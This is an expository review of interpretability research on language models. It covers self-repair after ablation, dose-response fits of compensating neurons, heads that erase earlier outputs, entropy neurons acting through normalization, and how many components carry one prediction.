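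Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair in every model, but it was usually incomplete and varied enormously from token to token. On some tokens the logit rose when they replaced a head that had been raising it. For some heads with sizeable direct effects, they saw no clear relation between the size of the effect on a token and how much the logit fell when they replaced the head. They still think ablation can usually identify the important heads, because importance varies so much between heads that one can lose a good part of its measured effect and still rank near the top. Ablation could easily misclassify heads near the cut-off.

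Some of the repair comes from normalization alone, which enlarges what remains when the loss of a head shortens the final residual stream. Let $S$ be the scale before the replacement and $S'$ the scale after it. For a head whose output goes straight to the end of the network,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

Suppose the correct token's centred logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and the scale shrinks so that $S/S' = 1.02$. The first term is +0.2 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. The 2 per cent change in scale cancels more than a third of the drop because it acts on the whole logit.

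Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism makes up for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. The figure is rough because they used only the 2 per cent of tokens on which each head had the largest direct effect, and capped the share on each token between 0 and 100 per cent because the raw values were too extreme to average. They note that it could partly reflect normalization outweighing the head's whole direct effect on 30 per cent of tokens. Elsewhere they describe the 30 per cent as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity.

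They also traced the repair to individual neurons in the last feed-forward layer. In Llama 7B, which has 11,008 neurons in that layer, they replaced one head and found the neuron that compensated most. On more than 40 per cent of the tokens they examined, that neuron restored at least a tenth of the head's direct effect. In three of the four models tested, the neurons that restored most typically had negative contributions in the intact network, which became less negative after the replacement.

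This result is easy to overinterpret, because the largest of 11,008 changes is bound to look impressive. About 40 per cent of the neurons changed by small amounts that largely cancelled out. The neurons that did the repairing also varied. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that repaired most on more than 16 per cent of the tokens examined. A list of repair neurons compiled on one prompt may therefore be of little use on another.

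### One or two neurons behind a true/false verdict

All these experiments compare an intact network with one that lacks a component. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that these two conditions are too few to show why the later components change, so they weakened a signal in steps and measured the response at each step.

The signal came from a task in which a model answers whether a statement is true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. The measure was the verdict margin, the average logit of the right answer's spellings ("true", "True" and so on) minus the average for the wrong answer's. Ahmad and colleagues used four models and kept only the pairs on which the model judged both statements correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs per model.

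In each model they identified one or two feed-forward neurons, which they call the core, that have a large effect on the output. They first noticed these neurons because their activations differed most sharply between true and false statements, not by ranking contributions. To measure the core's effect, they replaced each core neuron's activation with the one it has on the partner statement. Each margin in the table is a sum over the two statements of a pair.

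| Model | Core neurons | Margin, intact | Margin, core swapped | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1 | 7.78 | 3.67 | 52.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2 | 9.50 | 4.38 | 53.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2 | 18.76 | 8.46 | 54.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 2 | 11.59 | 5.03 | 56.6% |

Remarkably few neurons account for over half the margin, but that figure comes from a swap, which replaces their signal with the opposite one. If the margin falls roughly in proportion, setting the neurons to a neutral value would reduce it by only about half as much, or a little over a quarter of the margin. The core neurons greatly affect the size of the margin, but even after the full swap, the average margin still favoured the right answer in all four models.

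### The dose law

The amount of signal left in the core is what Ahmad and colleagues call the dose, $\lambda$. Let $a$ be a core neuron's activation on a statement and $a'$ its activation on the partner statement. With $m$ for the midpoint of the two and $\Delta = a' - a$, they set the activation to

$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\Delta .$$

For example, a neuron might have an activation of 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. On the true statement, $\lambda = 1$ leaves it at 6, $\lambda = 0$ sets it to the neutral value 4, and $\lambda = -1$ sets it to 2, which is the full swap.

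At each dose they then measured how much a later neuron $r$ contributes to the verdict. They replaced its activation with the value it takes on the partner statement, with the partner's core dosed in the same way, and recorded how far the margin fell. They call this fall $E_r(\lambda)$. It is positive if the neuron supports the verdict and negative if the neuron works against it. It is a total effect, not a direct one. Between $\lambda = -1$ and $\lambda = 1$, they found that it roughly follows a straight line,

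$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda .$$

The constant $\text{own}_r$ is the neuron's contribution when the core is neutral, so it reflects information that arrives by other routes. It has one value for true statements and another for false ones. The slope $\gamma_r$ is the part of the core's signal that reaches the verdict through this neuron. Ahmad and colleagues call a neuron with a positive slope a relay, since it passes the signal on, and one with a negative slope a counterweight, since it works against the signal.

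The table shows one counterweight neuron from each model, with values averaged over true and false statements. The measured values at the two ends should be close to $\text{own} + \gamma$ and $\text{own} - \gamma$.

| Model | own | γ | Measured, intact (λ = 1) | Measured, core swapped (λ = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | −0.015 | −0.032 | −0.05 | +0.02 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.218 | −0.727 | −1.07 | +0.54 |
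| Qwen 2.5 7B | −1.790 | −1.162 | −2.87 | −0.51 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.393 | −0.399 | −0.76 | +0.04 |

In the intact Mistral model, this neuron reduces the margin by about 0.8. With the core set to neutral, the line gives a reduction of about 0.4, and after the full swap the neuron has almost no effect. Removing the core's signal therefore lowers the margin by about 0.4 less than it otherwise would, although no component has changed its function. In Gemma, the contribution becomes positive after the swap, because the core then pushes towards the wrong answer and a neuron that works against it pushes towards the right one.

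Ahmad and colleagues fitted such lines to 81 later components, of which 54 were feed-forward neurons and most of the rest were parts of attention heads. The slope differed reliably from zero for 68 of the components, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Among the 54 neurons, 49 had such a slope, and 35 of those were counterweights. The high proportion of counterweights may not hold for neurons in general, because the researchers chose components whose output weights promote or suppress words such as "true", "false" and "fake". This excluded neurons that have the same effect but no readable link to those words.

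They fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1 before measuring the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5. The predictions missed by a median of 9 per cent of each component's range, and in the four models they accounted for between 65 and 91 per cent of the variance in the new measurements. Separate constants for true and false statements were necessary, because with a single constant the predictions for Mistral were worse than guessing each component's average. A slightly curved line through the same three points had about a sixth of the squared error at the new doses, so the response is gradual but not exactly straight. It levels off beyond the full swap.

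### Release of opposition, or components that switch on

Rushing and Nanda describe one way the Hydra effect, in which other components compensate for a removed one, could arise without a mechanism dedicated to compensation. An early layer might write a signal into the residual stream that a task needs to be done, and the first head able to do it might also write a signal that the task is complete. If that head is removed, the second signal never appears, and a later head does the task. In support, they found heads whose direct effect shrinks when they add the head's own output to its input. But heads that do basic jobs, such as attending to the previous token, did not seem to have replacements.

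Ahmad and colleagues propose instead that the opposition is always present and that removal releases it. If the signal weakens slightly, a component that switches on should stay at its usual level until the signal drops below some threshold, whereas one that was already opposing the signal should respond a little straight away. The gradual responses they measured favour their account on the task they studied.

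A negative slope doesn't always mean visible opposition in the intact network, though. Neuron 4907 in layer 24 of Mistral has $\text{own} = 0.095$ and $\gamma = -0.093$. In the intact model these almost cancel and the neuron contributes about 0.002, but with the core at neutral it contributes 0.095. Anyone who only compared the intact model with the altered one would conclude that an idle neuron had switched on. On the dose account, two influences on the neuron were cancelling, and the intervention removed one. The connection to the core already exists before the removal, but a list of contributions in the intact model would not show it.

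The same caution applies to Chinchilla. The late feed-forward layers that pushed the answer down less fit released opposition well. Attention layer 20 could have been in the same position as the Mistral neuron, or it could really have switched on, and we can't tell which from measurements of the intact and altered network alone. Ahmad and colleagues accept that their results don't rule out components that become active only after a removal.

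They tested the law on attention heads in GPT-2 Small, using sentences like the one about Mary and John, in which the model has to supply the right name. The core was a pair of heads that copy the name to the output. Of the ten later heads in a circuit that other researchers had mapped, seven followed the law, all as counterweights. Those researchers had labelled five of the seven "backup" heads because they appeared to take over when the main ones were missing. One head had by far the steepest slope, at −0.886 against −0.127 for the next. It usually lowers the logit of whatever token the model is about to predict.

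The dose scale also gives one reason ablation results are so noisy. Setting a core neuron to any value $v$ amounts to choosing the dose $\lambda = 2(m - v)/\Delta$. For the neuron with activations of 6 and 2, zero ablation on the true statement is a dose of −2, which goes further than a full swap. Mean ablation is neutral on average if the reference set has equal numbers of true and false statements, but the formula divides by $\Delta$, so a pair with nearly equal activations can receive an extreme dose. Among the pairs that Ahmad and colleagues examined, mean ablation produced doses of magnitude up to 5.1. The same ablation may therefore give two prompts very different doses. It is unknown how much of the noise in ordinary text this explains, because such text has no matched partner to define the scale.

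Normalization had almost no effect in the experiment. For the most responsive component in each of three of the models, it could explain at most 4.5 per cent of the change in contribution. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda, because replacing an activation with the opposite one doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream, whereas deleting a component usually does.

Ahmad and colleagues also tried to predict the size of the slope $\gamma$ from the weights alone, by measuring how well each component's input weights align with what the core writes. Within each model, the rank correlation between this alignment and the size of the slope was between 0.56 and 0.82. But the alignment was about as closely related to the component's contribution in the intact model, so they can't yet use it to single out the neurons that would respond to a removal. It also doesn't predict the slope's sign.

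### Less compensation in larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how much of the compensation comes from released opposition, again with sentences about two names. They removed attention heads that retrieve the right name and followed its lead over the wrong one. With the clean normalization scale as the fixed reference, the loss splits exactly:

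$$H = D - R - B - N .$$

Here $H$ is the loss at the output and $D$ is the direct contribution that the removed heads no longer make. $R$ is the drop in suppression by heads known to suppress the predicted name, $B$ is the net change in all other heads and feed-forward layers, and $N$ is the effect of normalization.

When the ten retrieval heads with the largest contributions were removed from GPT-2 XL, the rest of the network made up for 0.97 logits. The suppressing heads had been lowering the lead by 0.41 logits, and after the removal they lowered it by 0.32 less. The other components supplied 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for normalization. $B$ includes both the share from components that switched on and the share from every feed-forward layer that had been lowering the lead and now lowers it less. Reduced opposition could therefore account for well above a third of the compensation.

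Compensation also appeared when the heads were less accurate but still working. In Pythia-410M, Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of ten retrieval heads to 4-bit numbers, using a deliberately poor rounding method. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the lead fell by only 0.54. This fits a gradual response better than one that occurs only when a component is gone, although a loss of 1.70 logits is also large enough to cross a threshold.

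Compensation depended heavily on model size. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models at the point where the removed heads' direct contributions totalled 0.5 logits. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, compensated fully and ended with a slightly larger lead than before. The largest, with 12 billion, still lost about 0.38 logits. On this task, the removed heads' direct contribution was a much better guide to the damage in the largest model than in the smallest.

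Most of the difference came from the suppressing heads, which reduced the lead by 1.1 logits in the smallest model and only 0.2 in the largest. In the four smaller models, the lead was higher after some intermediate layers than at the output, so later layers reduced it. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the suppressing heads exist to correct this overshoot, which would give them a function in the intact network and answer the objection that self-repair wastes parameters. In the models they followed through training, suppression and overshoot broadly rose and fell together. They did not intervene on either one during training, so they cannot say that the overshoot causes the suppression to develop.

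## Contributions that are erased later, and neurons that act through normalization

Self-repair occurs when an experimenter removes a component and later layers compensate, but a direct contribution can mislead even in an unaltered network. Later layers may routinely cancel what a component adds, or the component may affect the output mainly by changing the normalization scale, which direct logit attribution holds fixed. In both cases, direct logit attribution correctly gives what the component adds to a logit, but that amount is a poor guide to the component's role.

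### An early head whose output later heads remove

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, studied GELU-4L, a language model with four layers and a residual stream 512 numbers wide. Elhage and colleagues had pointed out that the components of a transformer produce far more numbers than its stream has room for. They speculated that some components free up space by deleting what earlier ones wrote. To look for such deletion, Janiak and colleagues measured how much of a component's output $b$ is present in a vector $a$:

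$$\mathrm{PR}(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert b\rVert^2}.$$

The ratio is 1 if $b$ is fully present, 0 if none of it is left, and negative if the component of $a$ along $b$ points the opposite way. Suppose a head writes (2, 0) and the stream is then (2, 5). The ratio is 1. If a later head adds (−1.8, 1), the stream becomes (0.2, 6) and the ratio falls to 0.1.

They tracked every component's output through the layers on 300 samples of training text. The clearest case was L0H2, an attention head in layer 0, the first layer. Its ratio stayed at about 1 from when it wrote to the stream until the end of layer 1, then fell close to 0 after the attention heads of layer 2. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 wrote in the opposite direction to L0H2's output, and together they removed 90.7 per cent of it in the median case. The middle half of cases ranged from 70 to 113 per cent, so the heads sometimes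 wrote more than was needed to cancel the output.

Heads that always write the same vector could oppose L0H2 by coincidence. To rule this out, Janiak and colleagues subtracted L0H2's output from the input that the six heads use to compute what they write, but left it in the stream. The heads then almost stopped opposing it, and the ratio after layer 2's attention was 0.91 instead of 0.12. So the heads remove L0H2's output in response to its presence in their input. The ratio still fell after layer 2, which suggests later components also help remove it.

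Janiak and colleagues then measured how much L0H2 and the six erasing heads each contributed directly to the difference between the model's top two logits, at every position in 30 text samples. For the erasing heads, the team counted only the part of the output that disappears when the heads cannot detect L0H2. The two contributions had a correlation of −0.70. For every 1 logit that L0H2 added to the difference, the erasing heads removed 0.61 on average.

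Suppose L0H2 adds 2 to a logit and the erasing heads subtract 1.8 in response. Both rank high by contribution. Removing L0H2 also removes what the erasing heads respond to, so the logit falls by only 0.2 if nothing else uses L0H2's output. Removing the erasing heads' response leaves the 2 in place and raises the logit by 1.8. The contribution predicts the effect of removal exactly for the erasing heads but is ten times too large for L0H2. This is the kind of released opposition Ahmad and colleagues describe.

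### Prompts that make the attribution misleading

L0H2's output favours certain tokens whatever the text is about. Janiak and colleagues picked four of these tokens and, for each one, wrote a prompt where the model ranks that token first.

| Prompt | Top token | Runner-up | Lead in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" | bottom | top | 1.07 |
| "I went to university at Michigan" | State | University | 1.89 |
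| A Python class definition that breaks off after "def" | two underscores | get | 3.02 |
| "The church I go to is the Seventh-day Adventist" | Church | church | 0.94 |

On these prompts, direct logit attribution attributes a significant part of the lead to L0H2. Janiak and colleagues then replaced L0H2's input with the input it would receive on unrelated text of the same length, using 300 random samples. Its attributed contribution hardly changed, so it favours "bottom" over "top" even when the text has nothing to do with cupboards. When they repeated the test on the four other heads with the largest contributions to each prompt, those contributions changed greatly.

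They conclude that L0H2 does not directly contribute to these predictions, which slightly overstates the result. The test shows only that the head's contribution is constant, and a head with a constant output would give the same result even if no later head erased it. They also measured the attributed contribution in this test, not the model's actual lead. The evidence that later heads cancel most of the contribution comes from the earlier experiments on training text. Still, a head that adds the same amount on every input can't explain why the model chooses "bottom" on this prompt.

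Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging over prompts with different correct answers, because a constant push towards "bottom" gives the right answer no advantage on average. They also recommend combining the method with activation patching, which replaces a component's activation with its value from another run and recomputes the later layers. Oskin combines the two methods this way. Janiak and colleagues studied only one head in one small model, and they leave open how common erasure is elsewhere.

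### Neurons that write where the output matrix hardly reads

A component can also matter while contributing almost nothing directly. A neuron can directly change the output probabilities only by raising or lowering some tokens' logits more than others. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) found a last-layer neuron in a version of GPT-2 Medium that had the model's 15th-largest output vector, yet its effect on the logits varied less across the vocabulary than that of any other neuron in the model.

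A last-layer neuron can act indirectly only through the final normalization, because no layers follow it. When the researchers fixed one such neuron's activation at chosen values, the normalization scale rose sharply and the model became less certain, but the ranking of tokens by probability stayed largely the same. They called the neuron an entropy neuron. Entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible tokens.

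Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) worked out the mechanism in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. The output matrix of GPT-2 Small turns the 768 numbers of the final stream into 50,257 logits. A singular value decomposition of this matrix splits the stream into 768 directions and shows how strongly the matrix passes on each one. These strengths drop sharply to nearly zero around the 755th direction, so about a dozen directions have almost no effect on any logit. Entropy neurons write almost exclusively in those directions, which Stolfo and colleagues call an effective null space.

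Suppose the stream has three coordinates, and normalization divides it by its length and multiplies it by 10. Token A's logit is the first coordinate of the result, B's is the second, and C's is the first minus the second. No logit uses the result's third coordinate. Without the entropy neuron, the stream is (4, 3, 0), with length 5. The neuron adds 12 to the third coordinate, which increases the length to 13.

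| | Logit without the neuron | Logit with the neuron | Probability without | Probability with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 8.00 | 3.08 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Token B | 6.00 | 2.31 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Token C | 2.00 | 0.77 | 0.002 | 0.06 |

The neuron's direct contribution to every logit is exactly zero. If we remove the neuron and hold the scale fixed at 13, the logits don't change. If we recompute the scale, removing the neuron multiplies every logit by 2.6, and entropy falls from 0.82 to 0.38. The tokens keep the same order either way, because normalization divides all the logits by the same number.

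### Separating the two paths

To test this mechanism in GPT-2 Small, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured the absolute change in the loss. They did this once with the normalization recomputing, which gives the total effect TE, and once with its scale held fixed, which gives the direct effect DE. The share of the effect that passes through normalization is then

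$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{DE}}{\mathrm{TE}} .$$

If the loss changes by 0.010 when the scale recomputes and by 0.002 when it doesn't, the share is 0.8.

Stolfo and colleagues compared six entropy neurons with 100 randomly chosen neurons on 25,600 tokens of web text. For the random neurons, the direct and total effects did not differ significantly, so holding the normalization scale fixed seems to cause little error for ordinary neurons in that layer. For the entropy neurons, the direct effect was much smaller than the total effect, in some cases only a small fraction of it. Across the layer, the neurons that wrote most into the null space also had the largest share of their effect through normalization. They found the same pattern in Llama 2 7B and broadly consistent results in Pythia, Phi-2 and Gemma 2B.

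One entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small, number 2378 in the last layer, appears to work as a hedge. Its activity slightly raises the loss when the model is right, but prevents very large losses when the model is confident and wrong. The effect was strongest on repeated text. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model passages of 100 tokens twice in a row, and it predicted the second copy with high confidence. When they capped the neuron's activation at its average over the first copy, entropy during the second copy fell by up to 70 per cent.

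The same treatment of two other entropy neurons slightly raised entropy, so those neurons had been making the model more confident. This may be because a neuron can also shorten the stream. In the example, if other components had already put 12 in the third coordinate, a neuron that added −12 would bring the length back down to 5.

Stolfo and colleagues traced part of neuron 2378's activity to induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. When they forced three of these heads to attend to the first token instead, the neuron's activation fell close to its level in the first copy. *INTRYGUE* (2026) points out that this evidence comes from exact repetition, either artificial or in short natural phrases, so it is unclear whether the mechanism also operates when a model must reconcile a retrieved document with what it learned in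 training. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) considers the related idea that entropy neurons may regulate how much a model copies from its context.

An entropy neuron's importance depends on what is being explained. It has little influence on which token ranks highest, so a ranking by direct contribution correctly places it near the bottom when explaining the chosen token. But the same ranking understates its importance to the token's probability and the model's loss.

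Stolfo and colleagues also found token frequency neurons, which adjust confidence without using normalization. These neurons raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. Direct logit attribution captures this effect, but a reader who looks at the contribution to only one token's logit can't see that the neuron is shifting the whole vocabulary.

### Entropy neurons in a model without normalization

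If entropy neurons act through normalization, they should have no effect in a model that lacks it. Baroni and colleagues tested this on the GPT-2 models they had fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm. These models use a fixed average instead of the scale that LayerNorm computes for each token. The researchers made this change one LayerNorm at a time during fine-tuning.

The same three neurons were the strongest entropy neurons in three versions of GPT-2 Medium: the original, one with normalization removed, and a control that was fine-tuned similarly but kept its normalization. Replacing their activations with averages changed the loss most in the original, less in the control, and not at all in the version without normalization. Fine-tuning alone therefore reduces these neurons' effect on the loss but does not eliminate it, as removing normalization does.

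The average effect in the original model was small. Replacing all three activations lowered entropy by just over 3 per cent and changed the loss by 0.1 per cent. The 70 per cent drop on repeated text came from a different model, in a situation where the neuron is unusually active.

After the three neurons had lost all effect, they still had large output vectors and wrote mostly into the null space, so a neuron's weights can't show whether it matters. This weakens a conclusion in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), which identified entropy neurons by their weights in models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The two sets of neurons largely overlapped and had very similar weights, so the paper concludes that entropy neurons cannot explain why the models differ in confidence. But the same neurons could be more active in one model than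 in the other.

Models without normalization were overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53. Losing entropy neurons probably explains only part of this. When Baroni and colleagues disabled the top three entropy neurons in the GPT-2 Small control, its entropy matched the version without normalization, but the two models' losses still differed by about 2 per cent. They report that disabling the top three neurons in the original GPT-2 XL shifted confidence in the opposite direction from the smaller models.

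### Large contributions without effects, and effects without contributions

One experiment found mismatches in both directions among attention heads. Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied cases in which a language model writes one wrong plus or minus sign in an otherwise correct 4×4 determinant or integration by parts. At the position of the wrong sign, they measured each component's direct contribution to the lead of that sign over the right one. They then set individual heads to zero at that position and measured how the lead changed.

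| Head and task | Direct contribution to the lead | Change in the lead on removal |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 L36H33, determinants | +2.89 | −0.46, then +0.01 in a second run |
| Phi-4 L36H33, integrals | +3.99 | −0.23, then −0.04 in a second run |
| Gemma 3 27B L60H5, integrals | about 0 | −1.01 |
| Gemma 3 27B L60H4, integrals | −0.01 | +1.36 |

On integrals, the Phi head contributed more than any other head or feed-forward layer in the five models tested. Removing it should have lowered the lead by about 4 logits, but the lead barely changed. Both runs used the same text, so their results should have agreed closely. The gap between −0.46 and +0.01 casts some doubt on the measurement's precision, but both figures are far from −2.89.

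Agarwal and colleagues think redundancy explains Phi's resistance. On determinants, the wrong sign had a median lead of 17.8 logits, and about 15 late feed-forward layers contributed to it. When they simultaneously replaced the outputs of the 15 feed-forward layers that contributed most with averages, the lead fell by only 1.34 logits, although the largest of these layers alone had contributed 1.72. On integrals, the lead rose by 2.23 logits.

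In another test, they took five late feed-forward layers they had singled out in Phi and removed only the part of each layer's output along the direction separating minus from plus. This lowered the lead by 0.19 on new determinant problems, while doing the same to random sets of five layers lowered it by 2.70 on average. In Llama 3.3 70B, contributions better predicted the effect of removal. The last feed-forward layer contributed 3.06 logits on determinants, and removing the part of its output along the same kind of direction lowered the lead by 1.79 on new problems.

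The Gemma heads had smaller effects on new problems (−0.45 and +0.51), but in the same directions as before. When Agarwal and colleagues removed all the heads they had labelled as pushing towards the wrong sign, the lead fell by 0.80 and the sign changed in 5 of 73 cases. Removing control heads had almost no effect. They conclude that the heads act through later feed-forward layers. Some of the effect could also come through normalization, and an ablation with the normalization scale held fixed would separate the two routes.

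### Contributions from irrelevant text

A head's total contribution to the right answer combines what it adds from relevant and irrelevant text. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* separates the two. The models had to answer a question from the meaning of one relevant sentence rather than by copying a word from it. The sentence was hidden in 1,000 to 5,000 tokens of other text. A head's score is what it adds to the answer's logit from the relevant sentence, minus what it adds from an average stretch of other text of the same length.

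The researchers disabled the 50 highest-scoring heads in Qwen3-8B. ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, fell from 0.401 to 0, while disabling random heads left it near the original level. They also disabled the 50 lowest-scoring heads, all of which had negative scores. The paper describes these heads as making equally large contributions to the answer, but from irrelevant text. In all six models tested, disabling them did no more damage than disabling random heads.

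This experiment is weaker than it looks as evidence that a large contribution to the answer's logit can be unimportant. A score can also be negative because a head lowers the answer's logit when it reads the relevant sentence. For example, a head that adds −1 to the logit from that sentence and nothing from the rest scores −1, although it doesn't support the answer.

The ablation also leaves much of each head working, because it replaces only the query, the vector that determines where a head attends, with an average. The head still writes to the stream, but now spreads its attention roughly evenly over the text. If a head adds 0.001 logits from each of 3,000 irrelevant positions, for a total of 3, it would still add about 3 with even attention. The result shows that retrieval doesn't depend on where these heads attend, but not that it would still work without their output.

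Contributions from the relevant sentence were not always the best way to find important heads either. The researchers also scored heads in the same way using attention alone, ignoring what each head writes. Disabling the heads chosen by contribution did more damage in three of the six models, and the two scores did about equally well in two. Attention did better in the sixth, Gemma 3 27B, where disabling the top 20 heads by attention reduced ROUGE-L to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for the top 20 by contribution.

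The researchers also compared the contribution ranking with activation patching. They took each head's activation from a run that included the relevant sentence, inserted it into a run where the sentence was missing or scrambled, and measured how much of the answer's lead recovered. The two methods shared only two of their top ten heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma 3 12B. In Gemma, the contribution ranking included several first-layer heads that patching did not pick out. Later layers may cancel what those heads write, as they do with L0H2 in GELU-4L, or other heads may supply the same information. The comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations.

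## How many feed-forward neurons and attention channels carry one prediction

It is hard to count the components a prediction relies on when thousands of neurons raise a logit and thousands of others lower it, because the count depends on how one treats contributions that cancel. For the same predictions in the same model, the typical count is 53 under one convention and almost 24,000 under another.

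### Neurons that write the answer and neurons that activate them

Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, ranked the neurons of GPT-2 Large and Llama 7B without computing gradients or removing anything. Let $h$ be the residual stream as it enters a feed-forward layer. They applied the output matrix to $h$ as if the network ended there, and measured how much a neuron's own term raises the log probability of the answer $w$:

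$$\mathrm{Imp}_i = \log p(w \mid h + a_i v_i) - \log p(w \mid h).$$

They used a probability because only differences between logits affect the prediction, and they took its logarithm because plain increases in probability favoured the deepest layers.

Yu and Ananiadou compared this score with seven others by zeroing the ten neurons that each score ranked highest and then measuring the probability of the correct answer. The questions asked for languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers and months. The table gives their results in per cent, and "rank" is the answer's position among the tokens that a neuron's output vector promotes.

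| Score used to choose ten neurons | GPT-2 Large | Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No neurons removed | 7.1 | 21.5 |
| Increase in log probability | 3.4 | 9.2 |
| Log probability from the neuron's term alone | 3.6 | 10.8 |
| Increase in probability | 3.7 | 10.0 |
| Activation divided by rank | 4.0 | 13.0 |
| One divided by rank | 5.8 | 18.1 |
| Length of output vector | 7.1 | 21.3 |
| Activation times length | 8.1 | 22.6 |
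| Activation | 8.6 | 22.9 |

The new score did best, but only slightly better than the other two that use the answer's probability. The gap was larger between scores that take the answer into account and scores that don't. Removing the neurons with the largest activation times length, the measure Geva and colleagues used to find dominant neurons, made the answer slightly more likely. *NEAT* (2025), which later used the new score as a baseline, describes the score as the change in log probability when the neuron is ablated, which would be a total effect rather than a direct one.

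In Llama 7B, negative scores cancelled most of the positive ones. The scores of all feed-forward neurons added up to between 2.5 and 6.5, depending on the type of answer, while the positive scores alone added up to between 69 and 91. The scores of the top 100 neurons added up to more than the total for all neurons. Zeroing these 100 neurons together with the top 200 attention neurons reduced the answer's probability by more than 99 per cent, while zeroing 300 random neurons reduced it by less than 1 per cent.

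Yu and Ananiadou distinguish value neurons, which directly raise the answer's probability, from query neurons, which are earlier neurons that help activate the value neurons. To find query neurons, they took the dot product of an earlier neuron's output vector and the value neuron's input weights. Zeroing 1,000 query neurons in the shallower layers lowered the answer's probability by about 95 per cent in both models, compared with about 1 per cent for 1,000 random neurons. Few of the query neurons promoted tokens related to the answer, so a ranking by direct contribution would miss many neurons that the answer depends on.

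### Three ways to reach 90 per cent

Oskin counted components using their direct contributions to the final logit. An attention head's output, like a feed-forward layer's, is a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by a number, and Oskin calls each term in the head's sum a channel. The main experiments used a 12-layer model that Oskin trained, based on the design of GPT-2 Small. It has 36,864 feed-forward neurons and 9,216 attention channels, or 46,080 components in all.

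Let $\kappa_u$ be the contribution of component $u$. The number of components that make up 90 per cent of a prediction depends on whether the total is the net sum $\sum_u \kappa_u$, the sum of the positive contributions, or the absolute total $\sum_u |\kappa_u|$. For the first two, we add contributions from the largest $\kappa_u$ down. For the absolute total, we add the absolute values $|\kappa_u|$ from the largest down.

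Suppose there are nine contributions: 5, 4, 3, 3 and five of −2. The table gives the counts for this example and the medians Oskin found over 115 predictions. In each prediction, the model gave its top token a probability of at least 0.3.

| Total | Value in the example | 90 per cent of it | Components needed in the example | Components needed in Oskin's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net | 5 | 4.5 | 1 | 53 |
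| Positive | 15 | 13.5 | 4 | 11,974 |
| Absolute | 25 | 22.5 | 8 | 23,971 |

In the example, the 5 alone exceeds 90 per cent of the net. Reaching 90 per cent of the positive total, or 13.5, takes all four positive contributions, because the three largest add up to only 12. Reaching 90 per cent of the absolute total takes those four and four of the −2s, and these eight have a combined size of 23. Oskin argues for the net because the absolute total counts contributions against a token as part of what produces it.

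### What the count of 53 means

A count against the net gives the smallest number of components whose contributions add up to 90 per cent of the net. The components left out can still make large contributions that cancel one another. In the example, the running total goes from 5 to 9, 12 and 15 before the negative terms bring it back to 5. The first component alone reaches the 90 per cent threshold, so the count is one, but removing the component that contributes 4 would reduce the net from 5 to 1.

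In Oskin's model, the contributions against the predicted token typically totalled 20 times the net contribution, so the contributions for it must have totalled about 21 times the net. The 53 components therefore make up only about 4 per cent of the total in the token's favour. Across 18 models, the contributions against the predicted token were a median of seven times the net.

Oskin notes that changing the 90 per cent threshold has little effect on the count. At 80 per cent the count was about a fifth to a quarter lower, and at 99 per cent it was 16 to 25 per cent higher. The running total passes 90 per cent of the net on its way to a peak about 20 times higher, so it needs only a few more components to get from 90 to 99 per cent. The count's stability is therefore not evidence that little remains to be added.

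Oskin compared 100 pairs of positions where the last four tokens were the same but the model confidently predicted different next tokens. At the position where a token lost, the contributions against it came to 0.96 of those in its favour. The ratio was 0.97 for another token from the model's top 50 and 1.02 for a random token, so the negative contributions did not seem to be specific to the losing token. Most of the positive contributions were not specific to the winner either. In the six models compared, the runner-up's positive contributions came to between 94 and 99 per cent of the winner's. It is therefore reasonable to ignore most of these cancelling contributions when explaining why one token beat another, but the results don't show that the model could do without the components that produce them.

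About three quarters of the contributions on each side came from the components' average activations, which don't depend on the input. These constant contributions can distort the count. In one of the five copies of the model that trained successfully, four attention channels in layer 1 wrote large, nearly identical vectors at every position, and the count fell to one or two components, although that copy was as confident as the others. After Oskin subtracted each component's average, the count was 94. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, found similar constant credit in the first layer of GPT-2 Small. When they removed the task from the prompt, the credit for components known to perform it dropped sharply, but the credit for first-layer components did not.

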